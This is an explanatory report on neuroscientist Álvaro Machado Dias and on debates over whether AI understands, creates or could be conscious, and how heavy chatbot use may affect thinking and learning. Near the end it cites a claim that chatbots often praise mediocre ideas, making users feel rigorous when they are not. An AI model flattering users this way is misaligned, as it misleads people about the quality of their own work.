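# Álvaro Machado Dias on human cognition and machine intelligence

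## Who Álvaro Machado Dias is and where they write about AI and the brain

Álvaro Machado Dias is a Brazilian neuroscientist at the Federal University of São Paulo (UNIFESP), where they work on decision-making and brain stimulation. Dias also has a column in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo and a spot on the radio network CBN, and compares human brains with artificial intelligence for a general audience. Dias discusses whether AI systems understand or create, whether they could be conscious, and how heavy use of them may affect human thought.

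Understanding means grasping what words or situations mean, not just producing suitable responses. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system can do one without the other. Consciousness means having subjective experience. Someone can believe that a machine understands a sentence and still doubt that it feels anything, so whether a machine understands and whether it is conscious are separate questions.

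### University post and business interests

Sources differ on Dias's rank at UNIFESP. Dias (2023) signed *Metamodernidade está nos permitindo vencer o ceticismo* ("Metamodernity is letting us overcome scepticism"), a Folha column of 2 July, as "professor livre-docente", a Brazilian qualification above the doctorate that English CVs usually render as associate professor. Two later sources list Dias as "full professor". One is the speaker page for a talk on 5 June 2024 at Rio2C, a creative-industries conference in Rio de Janeiro. The other is *Alvaro Machado Dias*, a profile on the site of FAPESP, São Paulo's state research foundation, with data updated on 9 August 2025. Dias may have been promoted between the column and the talk, or "full professor" may be a generous translation, since the FAPESP text comes from Lattes, the national database where Brazilian researchers write their own CVs.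 Either rank is a senior post in a medical school, where Dias leads research in a clinical neuroscience laboratory.

Dias's business roles matter more to readers of the commentary. The 2023 byline lists Dias as a partner in Instituto Locomotiva, a market and opinion research firm, and in WeMind. Rio2C's page describes WeMind as an "innovation office" and adds a third partnership, MetaHuman. The FAPESP profile also lists Dias as lead scientist at Rhizom, a blockchain project. A partner in a firm that advises on innovation has some commercial interest in audiences finding new technology important. This doesn't show that Dias slants anything, but readers would want to know about such an interest in any columnist who covers the field.

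In the CV, Dias also claims two art installations. One, at the Inhotim art museum in Minas Gerais in 2013, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Dias, a co-author of the work, calls it the first Latin American art installation to involve neuroscience and the world's first demonstration of "social EEG". The other, Encephalon, was at the Museu do Amanhã, a science museum in Rio, and Dias calls it the biggest neuroscience installation in the world. A search found no independent coverage of either. FAPESP does not explain what "social EEG" means. If it means recording several people's brains at once while they interact, laboratories were already doing that in the 2000s.

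### What the research is about

Part of Dias's scientific work is on neuromodulation, which means altering the activity of nerve cells from outside. *Evaluation of the efficacy of transcranial direct current stimulation in the treatment* (Rabanea-Souza, Cirigola and colleagues, 2019), which Dias wrote with eight others, is a protocol for a clinical trial in people in the early stages of psychosis. The treatment aims to relieve cognitive symptoms by passing a weak current through the scalp. Patients are chosen at random to receive the real treatment, and the trial is double-blind, so the people involved do not know who receives it. The paper reports no results.

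Two other papers bear more directly on how one might compare a mind with a machine, although neither makes that comparison.

The earlier one is *The foundations of neuroanthropology* (2010), an opinion article Dias wrote alone while at the University of São Paulo. Neuroanthropology studies how brain activity relates to experiences specific to a culture. Dias asks what would make it a field of its own rather than ordinary neuroscience with exotic subjects.

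The test case is the subjective experience of the body. Neuroscientists had linked that experience to activity in two brain regions, the insula and the anterior cingulate, and had found the same regions active in long-term meditation, yoga and rituals that use the drug ayahuasca. Dias does not accept that these findings identify the basis of the experience. The anthropologist Thomas Csordas, who had studied healing among charismatic Christians in North America, wanted to know why they experienced evil and the divine in the specific way they did. Telling him that they were in a trance, and which brain regions are active in a trance, does not answer his question.

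Dias then proposes studies that might bridge the gap. One would compare the brains of a spiritual leader and a follower in trance, to see whether they differ only in the way that people of different social status in a city do. Another would compare speaking in tongues with normal speech. The most practical would scan a person who has taken a ritual drug in a hospital, then repeat the scan at the ceremony with the scanner brought there. If the two scans differ, the setting helps shape the brain activity, and a laboratory study of the drug alone would not capture that. Dias concludes that studies of brain activity alone fall outside the new field.

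That is a sensible argument about what counts as an explanation, but Dias had no data showing that the hospital scan and the field scan would differ.

The later paper, *Neural Correlates of Preference* (Akiba, Costa and colleagues, 2019, with Dias as last author), reports an experiment that looked for bodily signals that predict how much a person likes a video. Liking is basic to decision-making because it provides the feedback that guides how people respond to what they encounter. Earlier studies had mostly asked for one rating at the end of a film, which gives too much weight to the opening and the ending. In this experiment, 28 healthy adults, most in their twenties, turned a knob while they watched, clockwise for liking and counterclockwise for disliking, with no upper or lower limit.

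Each person watched three one-minute clips without speech: a roller-coaster ride, a comic advertisement about a man stuck full of acupuncture needles in a burning building, and a series of landscapes. During the clips, the researchers recorded EEG from 12 sensors, along with heartbeat, eye movements and pupil size. For each clip, they found the moments of highest and lowest rating and used the signals from the seconds just before to build a statistical model that predicted how far a person's ratings swung.

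The three models had little in common. For the roller coaster, the useful signals were fast beta waves at two sensors on the right side of the head, over the central and parietal areas. For the comedy, the only useful signal was slower alpha waves at the right front. The landscape model used six signals, including pupil size. A bigger change in one of the beta signals went with a wider swing in ratings for the roller coaster but a narrower one for the landscapes. Heart rate was higher before the best-liked moment of the roller coaster and lower before that of the comedy.

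Akiba and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one bodily signature of liking. They give the example of relaxation, which means that a meditation session is going well but that a horror film has failed.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The models accounted for about 30%, 33% and 49% of the variation between people, after a correction for the number of signals in each. The paper wrongly describes the first two figures as roughly 30% better than chance. A more serious problem is that the researchers started with between 16 and 19 candidate signals per clip, used a stepwise procedure to discard the weak ones, and fitted each model to all 28 people, with nobody held back to test it on. This approach will fairly often find a decent fit in noise. Each category also had only one clip, so the "comedy" result is based on a single insurance advertisement. The researchers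 acknowledge the small, uniform sample and the single clips, and present the study as a proof of concept. They also suggest using the method in marketing research, and declare no conflict of interest.

Both papers caution against reading a mental state directly from a brain signal without asking what the person was doing and where. Applied to AI, the same caution would mean that a machine could reach a human-like answer by a very different process, and that inner workings resembling a brain's would not by themselves give it a person's experience. Dias makes neither point about AI in these papers, the first of which is now 16 years old.

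### Columns, radio and talks

Dias's views on AI reach the public mainly through Folha, CBN and talks. The Folha column was running by July 2023, and Rio2C listed Dias as a columnist for both Folha and CBN by June 2024. Searches found no start date for either role, and nothing linking Dias to UOL Tilt, the technology section of a large Brazilian web portal. The only column found in full, from July 2023, is about cultural change, not AI.

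That column is still a useful example of how Dias argues for general readers. Dias claims that Western culture is leaving postmodern irony behind for a more sincere and practical period called "metamodernity", and borrows from neuroscience to explain how a passing trend becomes part of a culture. A trend lasts if it forms "synapses" with the other big changes of its time. Enough synapses make up a "brain", which works independently of the ideas that built it and starts to determine what people find acceptable or tasteful. In this analogy, rejection is one of postmodernism's main neurotransmitters.

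The metaphor is lively, and nothing in the column suggests that Dias means it literally. But he calls something without neurons a "brain" because of how its parts connect, a habit worth remembering when the subject is an artificial network.

The column also touches on Dias's research field. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational choice, and from the 1950s Maurice Allais and others showed that real people decide differently depending on the context. Dias treats this as part of a wider loss of faith in universal theories, but they object to where that loss of faith led. Dias attacks the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard for refusing to let rival accounts of the world compete on evidence, and blames that attitude in part for distrust of vaccines. The column itself offers little evidence that a new era has begun, only examples from art and politics and what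 Dias reports having observed, so it should be given the weight of an essay.

### How a language model learns and how a brain does

Most of this debate is about large language models. Developers train these AI systems on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

In the first stage, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then convert these numbers into a probability for every token that could follow. The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

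Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Brazil is Brasília", and the model has been given everything except the last word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Brasília", which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.1 for 90%. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. The parameters come to reflect grammar and geography without anyone entering either by hand, because both help with prediction.

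A model fresh from this stage continues text, but its continuations aren't necessarily helpful. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then on feedback. People or other models score its responses, or a program checks whether its code runs and its arithmetic is correct, and training makes the successful kinds of response more likely. After release, the parameters normally stay fixed. Within a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its input, including notes from earlier sessions, without changing its parameters. Many current models also take in images and sound and can operate other software.

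Brains also learn by changing connections. A neuron fires an electrical pulse, which releases chemicals at its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes those neurons more or less likely to fire. An exhibit text at the Museu do Amanhã gives the usual short version, that firing forms connections and creates new circuits with each experience, which affects how people think and act. A synapse tends to strengthen when the neuron on one side repeatedly helps trigger the neuron on the other. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, adjusts this process by signaling when things turn out better or worse than expected. Developers do something similar when they train models on feedback. Neuroscientists still don't know whether brains do anything like backpropagation.

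Two differences matter for judging Dias's comparisons. The first is that a brain belongs to a living body. A child learns the word "hot" while encountering hot things, which can hurt. Embodiment is the view that thought depends on having a body that acts in the world and must keep itself alive. (The anthropologists in Dias's 2010 article use "embodiment" to mean the experience of having a body.) If the view is right, more text and more parameters will not give a language model what it lacks. Otherwise, the body is only one of several ways to get the information.

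The second difference is that a brain keeps changing with use throughout life, so it matters which tasks a person keeps doing. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task, such as remembering or composing, to an outside tool. People do this when they write a shopping list or ask a chatbot to write an essay. When a student has a chatbot write an essay, the chatbot's parameters don't change, but the student misses the practice.

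## Whether AI understands, creates, is intelligent or could be conscious

Searches found no column, interview or talk in which Dias says whether AI systems understand, create, are intelligent or could be conscious, so it is unclear whose views Dias is closer to. Well-known and conflicting answers come from Miguel Nicolelis, another Brazilian neuroscientist with a large public audience; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas.

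### Does intelligence need a body and an evolutionary history?

Nicolelis is best known for brain-machine interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a robotic limb or a computer. His slogan is that AI is neither intelligent nor artificial. He defines intelligence as a product of natural selection that emerges when organisms deal with their surroundings and with each other. Software has no such history, so by his definition it can't be intelligent, however well it performs. By "not artificial" he means that people make these systems. *A inteligência artificial não é inteligente nem artificial* (Silva and Paniago, 2025) uses his criticism to argue for better scientific and technological literacy.

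Nicolelis made a similar case to Folha in July 2023, saying that AI is marketing rather than intelligence and that the mind is the result of millions of years of evolution. In *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis*, the computer scientist Setzer (2023) reprints the full interview and accepts some of its claims but rejects others. Nicolelis is still critical in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), where he says that ordinary people's lives would be no different if AI came to an end and complains of a "marketing of fear" around it. But his claim about ordinary people's lives concerns usefulness, and a system could be very useful without being intelligent.

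The slogan is weak because it depends entirely on a definition of intelligence. If only natural selection can produce intelligence, nothing a machine does could count as evidence against Nicolelis, and the dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence".

Nicolelis has a more substantial argument in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), where he and Ronald Cicurel argue that no digital computer could simulate a brain. Neurons firing together produce electromagnetic fields that act back on the neurons, and Cicurel and Nicolelis think no step-by-step program can capture this continuous loop. But engineers routinely simulate continuous fields on digital computers with small errors. The argument therefore needs evidence that thought depends on differences too fine to approximate, and no experiment has shown that. Even if no digital computer could simulate a brain, one might still be intelligent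 in some other way.

A neuroscientist quoted in Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, argues that nobody can extract memories, emotions or knowledge from a brain as they can from a computer. He is probably Nicolelis, since the conversation turns to brain-machine interfaces for paralysis and Parkinson's disease. The contrast with computers fits a hard disk better than a language model. What a model has learned about Brazilian geography is spread over a huge number of parameters, and nobody can read it off as a list of facts. However, a developer can copy all the parameters to another machine and get the same model, which nobody can do with a person.

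Agüera y Arcas also links intelligence to life, but draws the opposite conclusion. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life is a kind of computation and that brains evolved to predict. On this view, a model trained to predict text does some of what a brain does.

Part of his case is an experiment he ran with colleagues. They filled a computer's memory with short strings of random characters, some of which were instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it back into two. Nobody set a goal or rewarded any string. After millions of these runs, strings that copied themselves appeared and took over.

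The experiment makes it harder to insist that evolution can only happen in living tissue, but it is not evidence that a machine can understand a sentence.

### Do language models understand what they produce?

Floridi also rejects the word "intelligence". In *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2023), he argues, without relying on biology, that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. His favorite comparison is the dishwasher, which cleans plates without doing anything like what a person does at a sink. It works because people have built a closed box that suits its limitations. He thinks language models likewise get good results by manipulating text according to its statistical patterns, without understanding what it means.

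Floridi had earlier tried to show these limits by testing a model. In 2020 he and Massimo Chiriatti put questions of mathematics, meaning and ethics to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and concluded that it was not designed to pass any of the three tests. The mathematical part is out of date, since models now solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. Floridi's main thesis survives because it allows for machines that succeed at almost anything. But that is also its weakness, because the thesis, like Nicolelis's definition, leaves no achievement that would show a machine to be intelligent.

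In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), Agüera y Arcas disputes this, saying that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Teachers check whether a student understands something by asking questions, changing the example and seeing whether the answers still make sense. If a machine passes every such test, anyone who still denies that it understands has to explain what is missing and how anyone could detect it.

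He gave an example in The Economist the same year, from a conversation with LaMDA, a Google language model. In a story about three children in kindergarten, Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion while glancing at Ramesh, and Mateo squashes it in his fist. When asked what would be there when Mateo opened his hand, LaMDA described a crushed yellow flower, though the story had not mentioned a color. To answer, the model had to keep track of a hidden object and add the color from what it had learned about dandelions.

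That is suggestive, but it is one conversation, chosen by an employee of the company that built the model. The internet is full of stories about children and flowers. A fair test would involve asking many such questions, varying the details and counting the failures.

### Is machine output only recombination?

The neuroscientist quoted by Brasil de Fato also says that no machine generates knowledge and that doing so is a property of human beings. A common version of this idea is that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written. Mathematics is a good test of it because mathematicians can say exactly what was unknown before.

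In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that send each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. He conjectured that if such a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant is calculated from the map's derivatives and measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it.

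By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

It isn't hard to see how both can be true. To check a counterexample in three dimensions, a mathematician works out nine derivatives, combines them into the determinant and confirms that everything except a constant cancels. It is then enough to find two different points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can send one point back to two. Searching blindly is another matter. Three polynomials in three variables, with degree up to seven, have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient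 could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ combinations to try. (These figures only illustrate the scale and do not describe the actual counterexample.)

So the claim that models only rearrange existing text is false, at least if it means that they can't produce a result nobody had. No text contained a known counterexample for the model to repeat. The new map does combine familiar symbols and techniques, but so does every theorem people have proved, and in that sense recombination no longer separates machines from people.

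In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden more usefully distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities of an existing set of rules, and changing the rules. The counterexample best fits the second kind. Keller's question had already fixed what would count as an answer, and the model found one in a space too large to search blindly. That is real creativity by Boden's standard, but it doesn't show that a model would have thought of the question. It is also little evidence about creativity in novels or paintings, where no calculation can confirm that the result is any good.

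Mathematicians now know something they didn't know before, and a machine was central to finding it. Anyone who still claims that machines don't "generate knowledge" has to say that knowledge exists only once a conscious person has taken it in. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it concerns consciousness rather than what machines can discover.

### Can there be intelligence without consciousness?

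Floridi thinks that a machine can succeed at a task, such as playing chess or writing a contract, without intelligence or conscious experience, and that existing AI does this.

Agüera y Arcas leaves more room for machine consciousness. In his 2022 essay he suggests that much of intelligence is social. Holding a conversation requires a model of what the other person knows and wants, and a system that can model other minds might also model itself. Learning complex sequences and interacting with others may therefore be enough for general intelligence, and perhaps for consciousness too. But he also says there is no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who", because others can learn about a being's inner state only by interacting with it.

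However, conversation is poor evidence of whether a model has feelings. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient, based largely on his long conversations with it. According to The Washington Post, Agüera y Arcas was one of the two executives who looked into the claim and dismissed it. He had also talked with LaMDA at length, but he and Lemoine still disagreed. Google fired Lemoine in July.

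The Jacobian counterexample is strong evidence that a machine can solve a hard problem, but it is not evidence that the machine experienced anything while solving it. If "intelligence" means the ability to solve hard problems, then the machine has some. A system could, without contradiction, be intelligent in this sense and have no experience at all. It is harder to say whether today's models are such systems, because nobody has a test that could show that experience is absent.

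## What heavy use of AI may do to thinking and attention

Research for this report found no dated statement by Dias on how AI tools affect memory, reasoning, writing or attention, so the studies below can't be compared with Dias's views. In the 2023 Folha column, Dias discusses social media, but as a problem of trust. Dias writes that people tend to give an Instagram post the same weight as an editorial in a major newspaper, and puts much of the blame on Lyotard's philosophy rather than on the apps. Dias also says that former president Jair Bolsonaro's campaign sorted people into WhatsApp groups according to what they rejected.

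Others in the Brazilian press have made strong claims about AI and thinking. On 11 July 2025, the business newspaper Empresas & Negócios reported that people who wrote with ChatGPT had a 47% drop in "neural connectivity". It quoted a career consultant, Alexandre Weiler, who compared the brain to the muscles of someone who always takes the escalator. An opinion piece in O Popular, a newspaper in Goiás, argues that drafting and editing are themselves thinking, so a person who uses AI from the start of a project hands over the thinking too.

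### How offloading could weaken a skill or free effort

A student who writes an essay on the causes of a war without help practices remembering the reading, deciding what to argue, putting the points in order, finding the words, and noticing when one paragraph contradicts another.

Practicing recall helps memory more than it might seem to. In a 2006 study, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students read a short prose passage four times, while others read it once and then tried three times to recall it. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered 83% of the passage and the others 71%. Rereading was easier and felt fine at the time, but a week later the rereaders remembered 40%, while the students who had practiced recall remembered 61%.

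If a chatbot writes the essay, the student only reads and approves it. This gives practice at recognizing a decent argument, which is easier than producing one. The next essay will be about as hard to write alone as this one would have been, so the student will have the same reason to use the chatbot again. Experienced professionals who already write well may get rusty this way, but the worry is greater for students, who may never acquire the skill.

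But offloading can also help, because people can only keep a few things in mind at once. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) had people study one computer file and then another. People remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first, but not when saving was unreliable. Apparently, they had stopped trying to remember the saved file and put that effort into the second.

Whether offloading does harm therefore depends on what people hand over and how they use the time it saves. A statistics student who lets software do the arithmetic can spend that time considering whether the sample was fair, but a nine-year-old who does the same misses the practice needed to learn arithmetic.

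Specht and Gonçalves, in *Entre a autonomia e a automação*, compare the worry about heavy AI use with Socrates' criticism of writing, which he expected to make people forgetful. He was probably right that readers would memorize less, but writing also let them compare long arguments that few could have held in memory. Specht and Gonçalves also draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied the tasks that a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Good help eventually enables the learner to do these tasks alone. They call the risk with AI a "zone of proximal non-development", which presumably means that the help never ends and the learner never gets further.

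### The MIT essay experiment

Most of the alarm comes from one experiment, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab described in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They recruited 54 people aged 18 to 39 from the Boston area and split them into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, another with Google's search engine, and the third with no tool. Each participant had 20 minutes to answer an essay question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while 32 EEG sensors recorded their brain activity. Participants did this three times over four months, staying in the same group each time.

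After each essay, the researchers asked the writers to quote a sentence from it without looking. The 83.3% in the press reports comes from the first session, when 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote one correctly. Only two people in each of the other groups failed.

That difference is large, even for groups this small, but it narrowed in the later sessions, when participants knew the question was coming. It is also unsurprising, because people remember what they compose better than what they read, and ChatGPT users had composed less of their text. Chow reported in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills, According to a New MIT Study* that many of them were copying and pasting by the end, and being unable to quote pasted text does not mean that someone's memory has declined.

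The 47% figure is less solid. Kosmyna and colleagues estimated how far the signal at one sensor predicted the signal at another, then counted the connections that passed a statistical threshold. In the alpha band, the group without tools had 79 such connections and the ChatGPT group had 42, which is 47% fewer and almost certainly the source of the figure. But this compares two groups of people, so it doesn't show that anyone's connectivity fell by that amount. Nor is the number of connections above the threshold proportional to how hard a brain is working. It also depends heavily on where the threshold is set, because 32 sensors give 992 directed pairs in each frequency band.

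Even a perfectly measured difference between the groups would leave the main question open, because they were doing different things. One group was composing an essay, while the other was typing requests, reading the replies and pasting some of them in, so it would be odd if their EEGs had looked the same. Weiler's escalator analogy illustrates the problem. Sensors on the legs would pick up less muscle activity in a person riding an escalator than in one climbing the stairs, but that wouldn't show whether the rider's muscles had wasted away. Finding that out would require testing both people on the stairs.

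Empresas & Negócios goes further and links the weaker alpha and beta waves to creative and critical thinking. Dias's 2019 experiment on how much people liked videos is a reason to doubt that link, because the same beta signal was associated with higher ratings for one clip and lower ratings for another.

In an optional fourth session, Kosmyna and colleagues had 18 participants return to a topic they had already written about. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and the nine who had written unaided now used it. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users failed to quote from their new essay, compared with one of the nine in the other group. The former ChatGPT users also had weaker brain connectivity than the unaided writers had reached by their third essay.

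This is the most worrying result in the paper, and it is based on nine people. Practice could explain much of it. By their third essay, the unaided writers had already written two under the same conditions, whereas the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. Someone who had never used ChatGPT could show the same weaker brain waves on a first attempt. HackerNoon's summary of the study suggests that the former users' weaker waves probably came from bypassing deeper memory processes, which may also be true.

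Empresas & Negócios described the result as a defeat of "chronic" AI users by people who had never used the technology. In fact, the "chronic" users had written three essays with ChatGPT, an hour of work spread over four months, and the others had merely gone without it in the experiment. Itabira Online quotes the paper's statement that the ChatGPT group did consistently worse over four months, which also makes the exposure sound longer than it was. Oliveira and Quadros (2026), in *Iatrogênese pedagógica algorítmica*, treat the finding as evidence of lasting deficits and adapt the medical term for illness caused by treatment to name the harm that unsupervised AI use does in education. An hour of use is too little to establish or rule out lasting harm, and years of daily use could well do more than three essays did.

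### Heavy users and critical thinking

People hand over a good deal of thinking to AI. O Popular cites an analysis of more than 12,600 real cases of AI use in which at least a quarter of the main uses involved asking AI to do the hard part, such as making decisions or coming up with ideas. A count like this doesn't show whether people then stop thinking, since someone who asks for ten ideas may spend the afternoon critiquing them.

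For *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50. People who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means a perfect one where one measure falls as the other rises.) Heavier users also reported more cognitive offloading (+0.72), and people who offloaded more scored lower on critical thinking (−0.75). Gerlich concludes that offloading at least partly explains why AI use goes with weaker critical thinking.

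Those are very strong correlations for a survey of this kind, but they could have other explanations. People who find careful reasoning hard or tedious have more reason to get a chatbot to do it, so weaker thinking may have led to heavier AI use. Age could also explain the pattern, since the youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, used AI the most and scored lowest. They had also had less time to finish their education, and more education went with better scores. And when people answer questions about their habits and their thinking in one sitting, those with a modest or gloomy view of themselves may give themselves worse ratings on both.

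Statistical adjustment helps with factors a researcher has measured, such as age and schooling, but not with unmeasured ones. It also can't show whether AI use or the decline in thinking came first when all the answers come from the same day. Gerlich's offloading explanation has the same problem, because it requires AI use to come before the offloading and the offloading to come before the decline. Researchers could test it by following people for several years or by randomly assigning who gets the AI tool.

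### An experiment in Turkish schools

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties because the students who get the tool are then, on average, like those who don't. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics problems. Some used a version of GPT-4 that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and the rest had only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving one by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

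This is much better evidence of a weakened skill than the EEG study, because everyone sat the same exam without the tool. It also supports the more hopeful half of the subtitle of Frankel's (2025) New Scientist article, *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, which says that it "doesn't have to be that way". But the hint-giving version only avoided the harm. Its users had done more than twice as well in practice, yet they did no better in the exam.

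### Attention

None of these studies measured whether heavy AI use makes people worse at concentrating. Much of the popular worry about attention comes from older arguments about other technology. Nicholas Carr wrote in *The Shallows* (2010) that the internet trains people to be distracted, and Oxford's word of the year for 2024, "brain rot", is mainly about trivial online content. Results about short-video feeds don't necessarily apply to chatbots, because a feed moves viewers on every few seconds, while a chatbot can keep someone on one subject for an hour or end their interest in it with a quick answer.

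Attention matters when people check what a chatbot has written. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, and the Mexican university Tec de Monterrey describes two ways students fall into it. They may fail to deal with a problem in the material, or they may accept what the system tells them without verifying it. For example, a student might overlook that a chatbot's essay never mentions the main objection to its argument, or copy a wrong date from it into an exam answer.

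Weiler's advice to always question what AI says is sound but hard to follow. Better tools make fewer mistakes, and few people stay alert after fifty correct answers. O Popular's writer adds that chatbots often praise mediocre ideas, which makes people feel they have been rigorous when they haven't. Weiler also suggests drafting something before consulting AI, which is probably more useful. A person who has already worked out an answer will notice when the chatbot's is different, and then has to decide which is wrong.
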